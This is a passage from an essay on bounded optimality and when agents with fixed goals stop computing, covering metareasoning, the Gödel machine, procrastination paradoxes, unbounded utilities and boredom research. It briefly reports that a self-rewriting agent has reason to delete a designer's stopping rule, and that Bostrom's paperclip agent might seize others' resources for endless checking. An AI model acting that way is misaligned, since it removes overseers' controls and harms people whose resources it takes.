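Russell and Subramanian illustrate it with three procedures. The first takes 2 seconds and has quality 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and has quality 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and has quality 0.7. None of them finishes within a deadline of 1 second. The first is the best choice for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is the best for 8 seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program produces an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, no program can produce any answer before 2 seconds or one of quality 0.7 before 7 seconds.

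A speed-up of four is always enough if the program for each deadline is the best one for that deadline. When each contract is twice as long as the last, the longest finished contract is always more than a quarter as long as the total time used. So by time t, the fast machine has finished the best program for some deadline later than t.

The combined program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, it can stop then. If instead each second of delay lowers the answer's value by a fixed amount, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach. The program stops as soon as it has an answer that good. This works because every procedure in their model has a known running time and quality, so the program is guaranteed to reach the level. A search that may have no answer is not guaranteed to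 reach it.

### Who finds the best program?

Bounded optimality removes the regress from the agent, but somebody still has to write the program. If the agent will run for a limited time, a best program exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. In principle, one could find the best by running each program in every environment and comparing the results. But Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, used for tournament chess, could hold $2^{2^{26}}$ programs. That number has more than 20 million digits, so nobody could try them all.

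An agent can sometimes take a shortcut in deciding how long to think. For agents that run procedures in sequence, Russell and Subramanian give an algorithm that finds the best order in reasonable time. They also show that an agent can learn the procedures and their qualities from examples. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one of its length, and each estimate of quality is off by at most $\epsilon_q$, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. Such guarantees are rare for more complicated systems. In *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues doubted that the automated tools then used to choose a learning method for a dataset controlled their own search in a provably optimal way.

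The designer also has limited time and must decide when to stop looking for a better program. Whether the agent stops doesn't depend on how the designer handles this apparent regress. The counter in the main example stops after 219 failures, even if its designer stopped looking too soon. To answer Clark, the program doesn't have to be the best one, since even a counter that is off by a factor of two gets most of the possible gain.

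If the agent has unlimited time, choosing the best program can again be undecidable. Suppose one program acts immediately and gets a utility of 0.5, while another runs some Turing machine, waits for it to halt, and then gets a utility of 1, however long that took. The second program is better exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can pick the better program for every Turing machine. There may also be no best program. If an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n by waiting n days before it acts, and its program can be of any length, then for every program that eventually acts there is a better one that waits longer.

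Both examples work only if waiting doesn't lower utility. If each step of waiting lowers utility by 0.001, the second program is better only if the Turing machine halts in fewer than 500 steps, and anyone can check that by running the machine that long. So the designer can compare the programs under the same condition that guarantees an optimal agent will stop.

### Is metareasoning just the same problem again?

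In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) object to subtracting a penalty for thinking from utility. Suppose that finding the policy π with the highest utility U(π) is too hard. Metareasoning instead has the agent maximize U(π) − C(π), where C(π) is a penalty for the resources used to evaluate the policy. But if we call this difference U′(π), the agent now has to maximize U′, which is a problem of the same kind and typically a harder one. Solving it also takes resources that U′ leaves out. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can never fully account for its own resources for deliberation.

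This is a good objection to telling an agent to find the exact maximum of U′, but bounded optimality doesn't tell it to do that. Like the counter, a program can have the highest value without calculating a maximum. Ortega and colleagues accept that agents can use metareasoning and deny only that it is a formal solution to the problem of limited resources.

In their alternative, the agent tries to maximize U until something interrupts it at a moment it can't foresee. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have been weighing utility against the effort of thinking. The agent starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, and deliberation changes this to P(x). The best P maximizes the "free energy"

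$$F[P] = \sum_x P(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its starting probabilities, which stands for the work of deliberating. The number α represents the agent's resources. If α is close to 0, the agent chooses almost as it would have without thinking, and if α is very large, it almost always chooses the best option. The solution is

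$$P(x) \propto Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}.$$

An agent can choose with these probabilities without calculating them. Ortega and colleagues give the example of looking for a long straw in an enormous heap. The agent picks one straw at random according to Q, instead of measuring them all, and accepts it with probability $e^{\alpha(U(x) - U^*)}$, where U* is the highest utility it could get. If it rejects that straw, it picks another.

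Suppose that 1% of the options have a utility of 1, the rest have a utility of 0, and U* is 1. If α is 4.6, the agent accepts every good option it draws and about one in 99 of the bad ones. It ends up with a good option half the time, after 50 draws on average. If α is 9.2, it ends up with a good option 99% of the time, after about 99 draws. These figures are the same for a thousand options as for a billion.

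This agent has a fixed utility function and never calculates when to stop, but it stops with probability one because every draw has at least a small chance of acceptance. It stops even if the heap contains no good options, though it then takes about 99 draws on average when α is 4.6 and almost 10,000 when α is 9.2. A badly chosen α can therefore waste a lot of effort. Ortega and colleagues assume that α can sum up all the limits on an agent's resources, but the agent's designer still has to choose α, just as the designer of a timer has to choose a number of steps.

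### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, described a very different design in 2003. His Gödel machine has a fixed utility function, usually the expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime. It can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

1. The machine starts with some program for acting in the world. Alongside this it runs a proof searcher, which goes through possible proofs in a systematic order.
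2. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its utility function, what its designers know about the environment, and its whole initial program, including the proof searcher.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that, for some particular new piece of code,

$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{leave the present program running}),$$

where u is the expected utility from that moment on.

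4. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new code, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine keeps its present program, the proof searcher continues and might find an even better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the inequality accounts for that possibility and the time the extra search would take. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that searching further before switching would gain the machine nothing on average. Schmidhuber argues that this makes higher levels unnecessary, since the same comparison covers the action, the search for better programs and the search for better ways of searching.

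The guarantee applies only at the moment of a rewrite. It doesn't limit how long the machine may wait for its first proof, and until then the machine runs only its initial program, in whatever time the proof searcher leaves. A bounded-optimal program has the highest value whether or not anyone can prove it, but a Gödel machine can't adopt an improvement that it can't prove, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem there will be some.

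Suppose that part of a Gödel machine's initial program watches Reshetnikov's 215-state Turing machine, and that the Gödel machine would get a large prize if the Turing machine ever halted. The Gödel machine's axioms are no stronger than ZFC. If ZFC is sound, the Turing machine never halts, so the Gödel machine would do better to delete the watcher and use the time for something else, even if the time is worth much less than the prize. But a proof that deletion is better would also prove that the Turing machine never halts, which ZFC can't prove. The Gödel machine therefore keeps the watcher forever, unless it finds some other rewrite that it can prove is better. An agent that acted on probabilities could delete the watcher once the probability of halting was so low that the expected prize was worth less than the time.

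## When does a fixed goal lead to endless computation?

The Gödel machine that can never delete its watcher fits part of Clark's description, because its utility function stays the same while it computes forever on a task that cannot succeed. Some other agents with fixed goals also compute forever. The theorem that an optimal agent stops with probability one assumes that the agent can stop at any time, that utilities are bounded, and that every computation lowers utility by at least some fixed amount. If any of these assumptions fails, an agent may never stop, and in some cases it is right not to.

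### Agents that may stop only with proof

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines when a committed agent may give up a goal. In their logic, an agent with a persistent goal wants something it believes isn't yet true, and it keeps the goal at least until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. This commitment is useful because an agent that dropped its plans at every setback would finish very little.

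If a task is undecidable, the agent may never come to believe either that it has succeeded or that it never will. For example, suppose an agent believes only what it has observed or what ZFC proves. If ZFC is sound, that agent can never drop the persistent goal of seeing Reshetnikov's 215-state machine halt.

An agent that looks for proofs has this problem far more often. Suppose it wants a proof in ZFC of some statement S. To give up, it has to prove in ZFC that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that ZFC doesn't prove S would also prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZFC can't prove this if it is consistent. The agent therefore can't give up searching for a proof that doesn't exist, even a proof that 0 = 1.

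The agent can avoid computing forever if "believes it is impossible" requires only a high probability. In the main example, an agent that had to be 99.9% sure that no answer exists would stop after 688 failures. This is much too late, since the best point to stop is after 219, and its expected net gain would be 106 instead of 291.

According to *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, an agent can also drop a persistent goal that is no longer relevant. If the agent began the search because it expected the result to be worth the computation, that reason disappears after 219 failures. The agent can then drop the search and keep the final goal the search was meant to serve.

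The search programs that Tuisov allows to stop only with a proof, or certificate, face a similar restriction. Their objective is to reach one with as little computing as possible on average. Suppose a route-finding program has found a 100 km route and has worked out that any better route must be at least 97 km long. It has to continue, although it can save at most 3 km.

On a finite map, this program eventually finishes. But if there is any chance that a search will never produce a certificate, every permitted policy has an infinite expected amount of computing. The objective then rates a clever search and a pointless one as equally bad. Tuisov's alternative is to minimize

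$$E[L + \lambda K],$$

where L is the loss from an imperfect answer, K is the amount of computing and λ is its price. The route-finding program can then stop as soon as further computing would cost more than driving the extra 3 km.

### When computing is free

The theorem puts no limit on how much an optimal agent computes if computing carries no utility penalty. In the main example, the probability that an answer exists keeps falling but never reaches zero. Without a penalty, the agent would always gain a little on average by taking another step, so it would search forever if there were no answer. That would be the right policy, because the agent would lose nothing by continuing to search.

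Under a strict ranking of goals, like Asimov's laws, an agent can compute without sacrificing any of its top goal if the computing uses up only things that rank lower. But a robot usually has several ways to protect people. If it spends an hour on one calculation, it isn't pulling somebody out of a fire during that hour, so the calculation takes time away from other ways of serving the top goal.

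Computation can also be endless when each step uses up less utility than the one before. Suppose the first step in the main example uses up 1 unit of utility and each later step uses up 2% less than the one before. The expected benefit of a step starts at 5 and falls by less than 1% after each failure, so it always exceeds the utility used up. The agent never gives up, but all the steps together use up at most 50 units. Its expected net gain is 458, compared with 291 when every step uses up 1 unit.

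An agent may never stop, even if it cares less about the distant future. Bostrom (2012) explains why in *The Superintelligent Will*, using the example of an agent that collects resources from space. If the agent discounts later gains at a constant rate, it applies the same discount to the resources it will use to obtain them. The comparison between resources gained and resources used is therefore the same for a probe launched today and one launched in a hundred million years.

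### No best moment to stop

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Good wine usually improves for some years and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter wine improves forever. When should its owner drink it?

Suppose that drinking the wine after n years is worth 1 − 1/n. Then no year is best, just as no program was best for an agent with the same reward for waiting, and an owner who always waits gets nothing. The owner knows exactly how good the wine will be in every year, so the problem involves no undecidable questions and almost no computing.

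It doesn't help if the owner can predict his own later choices. He should drink today if, and only if, he would not drink on any later day. No schedule satisfies this rule every day:

- If there is a last day on which he would drink, then on the following day he has nothing better to wait for, so he should drink on that day too.
- If there is no last day because he would always drink on some later day, he should wait every day, and then he never drinks.
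- If he would never drink, he should drink today.

A penalty for waiting solves the problem here too. If each year of waiting lowers utility by 0.0001, drinking after n years has utility 1 − 1/n − 0.0001n. The best choice is n = 100, which gives a utility of 0.98.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes worse cases. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so the man accepts. God makes the same offer again each evening, before the man can collect his reward. He accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

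Considering later choices isn't always enough. In another puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and Eve decides about them one at a time. She wants as much apple as possible, but above all she wants to stay in the Garden of Eden, and she will be expelled if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking any single piece leaves her better off, whatever she does about the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve is sure her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece and so lose the Garden.

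This is a concession to Clark, since an agent with a fixed goal can be rational at every step and still never stop. But Eve only lacks a way to bind herself, for example to take the first million pieces and no more. With that ability, she could stay in the Garden without changing what she wants. A timer that an agent cannot override would also work, but it has to be very reliable. If Eve had even a one in ten million chance of taking each later piece by mistake, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many.

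Arntzenius and colleagues don't think there is a correct number of pieces. When utility is bounded, they would advise choosing a large number, because that gets close to the best possible result. They can't give even that advice when someone can choose any finite lifespan and every extra year is worth as much as the last. They can say only that two years are better than one.

### The procrastination paradox

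The wine's owner at least gains something by waiting. An agent that gains nothing by waiting can also put off a task forever, if it trusts its own future reasoning too much. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the example of an agent that wants a certain button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each moment, it can press the button or leave things as they are. It reasons like this:

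1. If the agent does nothing now, it will face exactly the same choice at the next moment.
2. It will then either press the button or do nothing because it has proved that the button will get pressed anyway.
3. Whatever it proves is true.
4. So the button will get pressed in either case, and the agent can safely do nothing now.

The same argument works at every later moment, so the agent never presses the button.

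The argument fails at step 3 if the agent and its later versions all prove things in the same formal system. To complete the argument, the system would have to prove that whatever it proves is true. This would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind. An agent that uses ZFC therefore can't complete the argument. In Fallenstein and Soares's design, an agent takes a default action unless it has a proof that another action is at least as good, and here the default is to press the button.

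This agent also cannot justify some obviously safe changes to itself. To approve a new version that works in the same way, it would have to show that the new version's proofs will be reliable. Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial repairs. In the first, the agent starts with a strong system and gives each new version a slightly weaker one, but a finite chain of systems runs out, after seven changes in their example. The second uses an endless sequence of systems in which each version can trust the next about a limited class of statements. It requires later rewards to be discounted enough that all the possible rewards have a finite total.

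If pressing the button is worth 1 now and 1% less after each moment of delay, waiting is no longer as good as pressing it now. This agent compares the present value of doing one task at different times. Bostrom's agent instead decides whether to launch each further probe, and both the benefit and the downside shrink with each one.

The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. An online post, *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, describes an endless series of agents, each of which has to press the button only if it assigns a probability below 1 to a later agent pressing it. If every agent assigns probability 1, none has to press the button, and their beliefs can be consistent even though nobody ever presses it. A reader of the post explains the failure as a chain of reasoning without a starting point. If some agent had to be the last, it would press the button. Another reader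 finds the paradox hard to take seriously because it seems to need an infinite future, but any agent that plans as if it had unlimited time could make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists this mistake and the inability to justify safe changes as the two difficulties that a theory of agents trusting their future selves must avoid.

### Prizes that grow without limit

If utilities have no upper bound, an agent can have reason to continue a search that it considers almost hopeless. Suppose a search has a 50% chance of ever finishing. Judged before the search starts, the chance that it finishes at the first step is 1/4, and this chance halves with each later step. Finishing at the first step is worth 3, and the value of finishing triples with each later step. Each step lowers the agent's utility by 0.5. After every failed step, the search is less likely ever to finish, but the expected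 gain from the next step is still more than 0.5, so an agent that maximizes expected utility continues.

The first step has an expected benefit of 0.75, so it is worthwhile. After one failure, the next step has an expected benefit of 1.5. After ten failures, the agent is 99.9% sure that the search will never finish, but one more step has an expected benefit of 86. The expected benefit keeps rising, so the agent keeps searching, and half the time it continues forever and wins nothing.

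As with the wine, there is no best time to stop, because any plan to stop after a given number of steps is worse than some plan to stop later. Never stopping has an infinite expected prize and an infinite expected penalty, so its expected utility is undefined.

An upper bound on the prize solves this. If the prize stops growing at a million, the agent gives up after 20 failures, and if it stops at a trillion, after 40. Even a very high bound ends the search quickly because the probability that the search will ever finish keeps halving.

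The trouble in this example comes from odds and prizes chosen to cause it. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves that the trouble is much more general for an agent that considers every computable possibility. The agent has to predict an unknown environment, and it gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits what it has seen. These probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are well defined if and only if the utility function is bounded.

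The proof uses a function similar to the busy beaver function. If the hypotheses are numbered, the computable lower limit restricts how fast their probabilities can shrink as the numbers increase. But some hypotheses predict enormous gains or losses, and the largest gain or loss among the first n hypotheses exceeds any computable function of n infinitely often. So when the agent multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the utility it predicts, infinitely many of the products are at least 1 in size, and their sum does not converge.

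De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to whole policies for agents whose utility depends on everything they will ever perceive. If this utility has no upper bound and meets a mild computability condition, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to decide whether to stop computing or continue. De Blanc considers several changes, such as removing some hypotheses or using an uncomputable utility function, and thinks bounding the utility function may be the simplest.

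Whether rational agents must have bounded utilities is disputed. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarizes an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that they should. If utilities were unbounded, for any probability, however tiny, there would be a prize so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that probability of winning it. Arntzenius and colleagues would accept a ban on unbounded utilities only as a last resort, because it seems ad hoc to them. The question is easier for someone designing an agent, who can choose a bounded utility function at the start and never change it.

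### Checking a finished task

An agent can also compute forever about a task it has already completed. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might check that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications, then check again in case the first check was wrong. Each check achieves less than the last, but if checking sacrifices nothing the agent values and no other action has a higher expected utility, the agent keeps checking and acquires more resources to do so.

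Suppose that success is worth 1, that the agent can correct any fault it finds, and that each check halves the probability that something is still wrong. In the worst case, the agent starts out certain that there is a fault. The nth check then raises the probability of success by $2^{-n}$, so at a price of c per check the agent should continue while

$$2^{-n} > c.$$

The agent makes 29 checks if c is $10^{-9}$ and 99 if c is $10^{-30}$, so reducing c by a factor of $10^{21}$ only a little more than triples the number of checks. Any fixed positive c, however small, leads to a modest number of checks. The checks are worth making only if the agent can correct faults, because a check that cannot change what the agent does does not help it make paperclips.

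If checks are free, the agent never stops, even though all the checks after the 99th together add less than $2 \times 10^{-30}$ to its expected utility. The endless checking doesn't harm the agent's goal, since it already has its paperclips, but it could harm others if the agent takes their resources to continue.

A small loss of utility per check may not prevent endless checking if the agent can eliminate that loss. If each check lowers utility by $10^{-9}$, the agent loses about $3.1 \times 10^{-8}$ in total from its 29 checks and the small remaining chance of a fault. Suppose it could give up $10^{-8}$ once for equipment that let it check without further loss. It would do better to get the equipment at once and then check forever. Bostrom expects something like this from a very advanced agent, because after building one self-reproducing space probe it could collect resources from much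 of the observable universe with almost no further effort.

A designer could write a fixed penalty for each check into the utility function. Unlike the price of energy, this penalty would not fall with new equipment. The designer could also program the agent to stop when the probability of success exceeds 99.9999%, which takes 20 checks in the example. The agent doesn't need to be certain that it has passed this threshold, as long as the program stops when the calculated probability passes it. However, an agent that can rewrite its program has a reason to delete this stopping rule if its utility function still rewards only success.

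### Is undecidability to blame?

We can test whether undecidability causes the trouble in these cases by supposing that each agent has an oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. An agent that may stop only with proof could ask whether its search would ever succeed, and drop it if the answer was no. An agent with free computing time and an endless search could do the same, as could the agent whose prize keeps tripling.

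The oracle would not help the wine's owner, who already knows everything relevant. It would not stop the paperclip agent either, because each check finishes and the next one is still worth making. If real coin tosses decided when the tripling prize was won, the oracle would not help there, since it can't predict coins. De Blanc's sums would still not converge, whatever the agent could compute. In the online post about the button, the agents have an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device, but they may still never press the button.

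Undecidability alone doesn't keep an agent computing, even where the oracle would help. The agent in the main example has no oracle, but it gives up because each step reduces its utility and it is allowed to stop.

Requiring proof can also be disastrous when a problem is decidable. A chess program that had to prove its first move was best before making it would run out of time in every game.

### Computing forever while still acting

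An agent that never stops computing may still accomplish something. The paperclip agent, for example, makes its paperclips and then checks forever. A persistent goal keeps an agent from abandoning a task, but the agent may still spend most of its time on other work.

By contrast, the wine's owner and the agent with the button accomplish nothing even though each of their calculations ends. Each time, they reason briefly, conclude that they should wait, and later do the same again. Neither faster computers nor a time limit on each calculation would help them.

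The default action in Fallenstein and Soares's design deals with the opposite problem, in which an agent can't act until it has found a proof. The default action works only if the proof search always returns a result, so the search needs its own time limit. An agent would compute forever and accomplish nothing, as Clark fears, only if its designer left out both the time limit and the default action and let a single task take all of the agent's time.

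## Does a limited agent ever need to change its goal?

A time limit and a default action can keep an agent from computing forever without changing its goal. Clark could answer that giving up a task is the same as giving up a goal. The work ends either way, so an observer can tell the two apart only if circumstances change afterwards.

The agent in the example quit its search after 219 failed steps, when each step lowered its utility by 1 and the answer was worth 1,000. If computing later takes fewer resources, so that a step lowers utility by only 0.1, the agent will resume its search as long as its utility function hasn't changed. It still believes there is a 10% chance that an answer exists, so the next step has an expected benefit of almost 1, ten times the utility it uses up. The agent will search for up to 239 more steps, or 458 in total. It has a 9% chance of finding the answer in those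 extra steps, and its expected net gain is about 68. An agent that had stopped caring about the answer would have no reason to resume, however little each step lowered its utility.

The same difference appears when each step still takes 1 unit and someone offers to provide the answer if there is one. An agent that still wants the answer would give as much as 100 units for this offer, even though it would not spend 1 unit on another step of its own computation. An agent that no longer cares about the answer would give nothing.

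Failing to resume is evidence of a changed goal, but not proof. The program that only counts to 219 and stops would not resume either, because it never checks the price. An agent may also be unable to resume because it has sold its computer. An observer has to rule out such explanations before concluding that the goal changed.

### What boredom tracks

The boy with the unsolvable Rubik's Cube kept picking it up for months, which is evidence against Clark's claim that a bored mind replaces its goal. If Clark is right, bored people should behave like the agent that stopped caring.

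Several psychological theories would predict this. In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues proposed that the feeling of mental effort measures what a person loses by continuing a task, above all the benefits of using the same mental resources for something else. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, an online summary, applies this to boredom: a task feels more boring when something more rewarding is available. Boredom would then be an estimate of what an agent gives up by continuing to compute, and it should fade when the alternatives get worse. *When do we experience effort?*, a paper from January 2026, rejects this account of effort, along with all others in which the feeling signals what a person uses up or gives up by doing a task.

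Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, developed the idea into a model that also explains why boredom grows with time. They add two quantities for each option,

$$Q_{VOI} = Q + VOI,$$

where Q is the reward the agent expects from the option on present knowledge, and VOI is the value of the information it would gain, measured by how much that information would improve later choices. A person is bored when the current task has a lower total than something else would.

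In one illustration, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always pays 1, and the other pays an amount that starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 each round with equal probability. The expected value of that amount stays at 0, but the longer the agent ignores the option, the further the amount may have moved.

Suppose the agent tries the changing option once and then keeps whichever option looks better for three more rounds. Trying it loses 1 unit on average, because the agent gives up a sure payment of 1.

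- After two changes, the option pays 2 with probability 1/4. Switching to it would then gain 1 per round, so the information is worth 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the agent should stay where it is.
- After four changes, it pays 4 with probability 1/16 and 2 with probability 4/16. The information is worth 3 × (3/16 + 4/16), or about 1.3, and the agent should look.

If the changing option turns out to be worse, the agent goes back to the steady one. In this model, boredom makes an agent leave a task and later return to it without changing how it values rewards.

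Some of the evidence comes from three experiments in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana, Wilson and colleagues, 2016), which Agrawal and colleagues describe. In the first, people predicted the next number in a series of numbers between 0 and 100. The numbers clustered around a fixed average in one version and were completely random in another. In a third version, the experimenters told people each number beforehand. People reported more boredom when the accuracy of their predictions had stopped changing, a sign that they were no longer learning.

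In the second experiment, people could switch between the versions. They earned the most when they knew the number in advance, but they spent most of their time on the version with a pattern to learn. In the third experiment, people played a game with two options and knew what task would follow it. Those who expected a more interesting task rated the game as more boring and explored more within it, even though they couldn't leave it early.

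This last result suggests that boredom is a rough gauge. People who can't switch don't give up the more interesting task by continuing, yet they were more bored. Agrawal and colleagues also note that people's reports of their feelings may not reliably reflect the underlying process, and that calculating VOI exactly is intractable in most tasks.

Another finding they cite comes closer to the resumption test. Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson reduced people's boredom by promising donations to charity for good performance on the same task. If boredom replaced one goal with another, a larger reward for the abandoned goal would make no difference, but it would if the person wanted the same things throughout and the donations made the task a better way to get them.

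### A new goal for the sake of an old one

Other researchers describe boredom in words much closer to Clark's. *On the Function of Boredom* (2013) calls it an emotional signal to pursue a different goal. As people work towards a goal, their emotional response to it weakens, and at some point another goal seems likely to be more rewarding. Boredom then leads them to seek something different, even if it may be unpleasant. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou likewise holds that boredom pushes people out of situations that no longer satisfy them, and he thinks this helps keep them in line with their own projects.

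Both accounts need something that stays the same when a person's goal changes. A person can find that a new goal promises more reward than the old one only by measuring both on the same scale, and can be kept in line with their projects only if those projects still exist. In decision theory, the "goals" that boredom replaces would be subgoals, and the scale would be the utility function.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who later designed the Gödel machine, built this into artificial agents. Barto, Singh and Lewis credit him with introducing artificial curiosity to reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical reward. Schmidhuber's agents try to predict what they will observe, and their reward is the improvement in their predictions. If an agent's average error falls from 8 to 4, then to 2, then to 1, it gets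 rewards of 4, 2 and 1, and almost nothing once it has mastered the pattern. It also gets no reward for observing pure noise, because its error stays at 8.

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions would soon abandon a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. It would learn to predict "no counterexample yet", be right every time, and get no further reward. It would therefore stop searching without changing its goal. But it would stop too early for anyone who wanted the answer, because its reward doesn't depend on how much a counterexample is worth.

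Yudkowsky thinks that evolution made people prone to boredom because it was useful, and that people now value variety for its own sake. An agent that explores only to find the best option will eventually settle on one and repeat it forever, if it becomes confident that nothing better exists. Most people would hate such a life, even if they were certain that the repeated experience was the best one available. Geana and colleagues suggest that information may also have acquired a value of its own, which would explain why the people in their experiment gave up money to learn a pattern they would never need again.

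If this is right, some bored people would not resume a task when it takes less effort. But a fixed utility function can produce the same behaviour if it rewards variety. Suppose the first evening on a puzzle is worth 10 units, the second 9, the third 8, and so on, while an evening on any other pastime is worth 5. The person gives up the puzzle after six evenings and has no reason to return unless it becomes much more rewarding. The same utility function assigns these values on every evening.

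So boredom can be an estimate of what a person gives up by continuing, or a taste for variety, and neither requires a changing utility function. People's deepest aims may still change for other reasons, but such changes aren't needed to explain why people stop what they are doing.

### How often to reconsider a plan

An agent that can return to abandoned tasks has to decide when to reconsider them. If it reconsiders them constantly, it gets nothing else done, but if it never does, it misses a fall in price that would make a task worth resuming.

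One design for artificial agents represents intentions separately from desires. An intention is a commitment to a plan, which the agent can drop while keeping the desire behind it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani traces this design to the philosopher Michael Bratman and looks for principles about when an agent ought to drop a commitment.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied the question experimentally in 1991, with agents that are very primitive by present standards. The agents moved around a simulated grid where holes appeared and vanished, and scored points by reaching holes in time. "Bold" agents finished each plan before making another, while "cautious" agents reconsidered at every step. When planning took time, bold agents did better in a slowly changing world, because cautious ones wasted effort reconsidering plans that were still good. In a fast-changing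 world, cautious agents did better. Agents also benefited from keeping to a plan but reconsidering it after certain events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

A simple calculation shows why neither extreme is best in general. Suppose that reconsidering lowers utility by k, that relevant changes happen on average r times per step, and that each unnoticed change loses the agent d per step until it reconsiders. If the agent reconsiders every m steps, a change goes unnoticed for about m/2 steps on average. The total loss per step is then roughly

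$$\frac{k}{m} + \frac{rdm}{2},$$

which is smallest when

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{2k}{rd}}.$$

With k = 2, d = 1 and one change every 100 steps, the agent should reconsider every 20 steps, losing about 0.2 per step. It would lose about 2 per step if it reconsidered at every step, and about 1 if it reconsidered every 200 steps. If changes came four times as often, it should reconsider every 10 steps.

All the agents in the grid kept the goal of scoring points throughout. The bold and cautious ones differed only in how long they kept an intention.

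### A different goal for a limited learner

Better support for Clark comes from experiments in which an agent performs badly because its goal is the same one its designer wants it to achieve.

In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked what reward evolution, or a designer, should give to a learner. They distinguish the learner's reward r from an outer measure F of how well its life has gone, such as the amount of food it has eaten. The optimal reward function is

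$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; E\left[F(h)\right],$$

where h is the history that results when the agent learns from reward r in an environment drawn at random from those it may encounter. The obvious choice is to reward exactly what F counts, but a limited learner may do better by F with a different reward.

An experiment tested this with a simulated bird on a three-by-three grid. Each row is a corridor with a dead end on the right, and walls separate the rows except in the left column. One worm is always at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. F is the number of worms the bird eats in 10,000 steps.

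The bird learns a model of its world from experience and always takes the best action according to the model. But the model assumes that the bird's current observations contain everything relevant, and it doesn't record which corridors the bird has just searched.

The researchers considered rewards that combine two parts. One is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is

$$1 - \frac{1}{c},$$

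where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. This is 0 for an action it took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.98 after fifty. A bird with this reward tires of whatever it has just done.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on actions not taken recently | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
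| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), a simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms ate fewer than two on average over 200,000 steps. Its model led it to expect food where it had found food before, so it stopped exploring. A bird whose reward gave most of the weight to novelty searched the corridors systematically and ate almost seven times as many worms as one that moved at random.

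This closely resembles what Clark describes. An agent with a single fixed goal gets stuck and accomplishes nothing until something much like boredom frees it. But the bird gets stuck because its model is bad. Undecidability plays no part, since the world has only nine squares. The better reward function is also as fixed as the worse one, and stays the same for all 10,000 steps. The researchers' measure of success stays the same too, and without a fixed measure they could not have called 408.70 worms an improvement.

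The designer's measure need not appear in the agent's program, as with the counter that stops after 219 failures. The experiment shows that the best program for a limited machine may pursue something other than what its designer values. A program whose goals change over time could also be best by such a measure, but the program in this experiment didn't need to change its goals.

### The need shrinks as the agent improves

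Sorg and colleagues tested how the benefit depends on the agent's limits. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. From the worst starting position, it needed to look eight steps ahead to reach the worm. With a planning depth of eight or more, rewarding it only for eating was optimal. With a depth of zero, the bird moved at random whatever its reward. At depths in between, the reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning.

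Sorg and colleagues also compared the bird that can't see the worm with one that remembers which corridors it has searched since its last meal. The bird with a memory ate 0.1153 worms per step, against 0.0745 for the bird without one when it had the best novelty reward. So a different goal made up for much, but not all, of the missing memory. They conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a goal that differs from its designer's.

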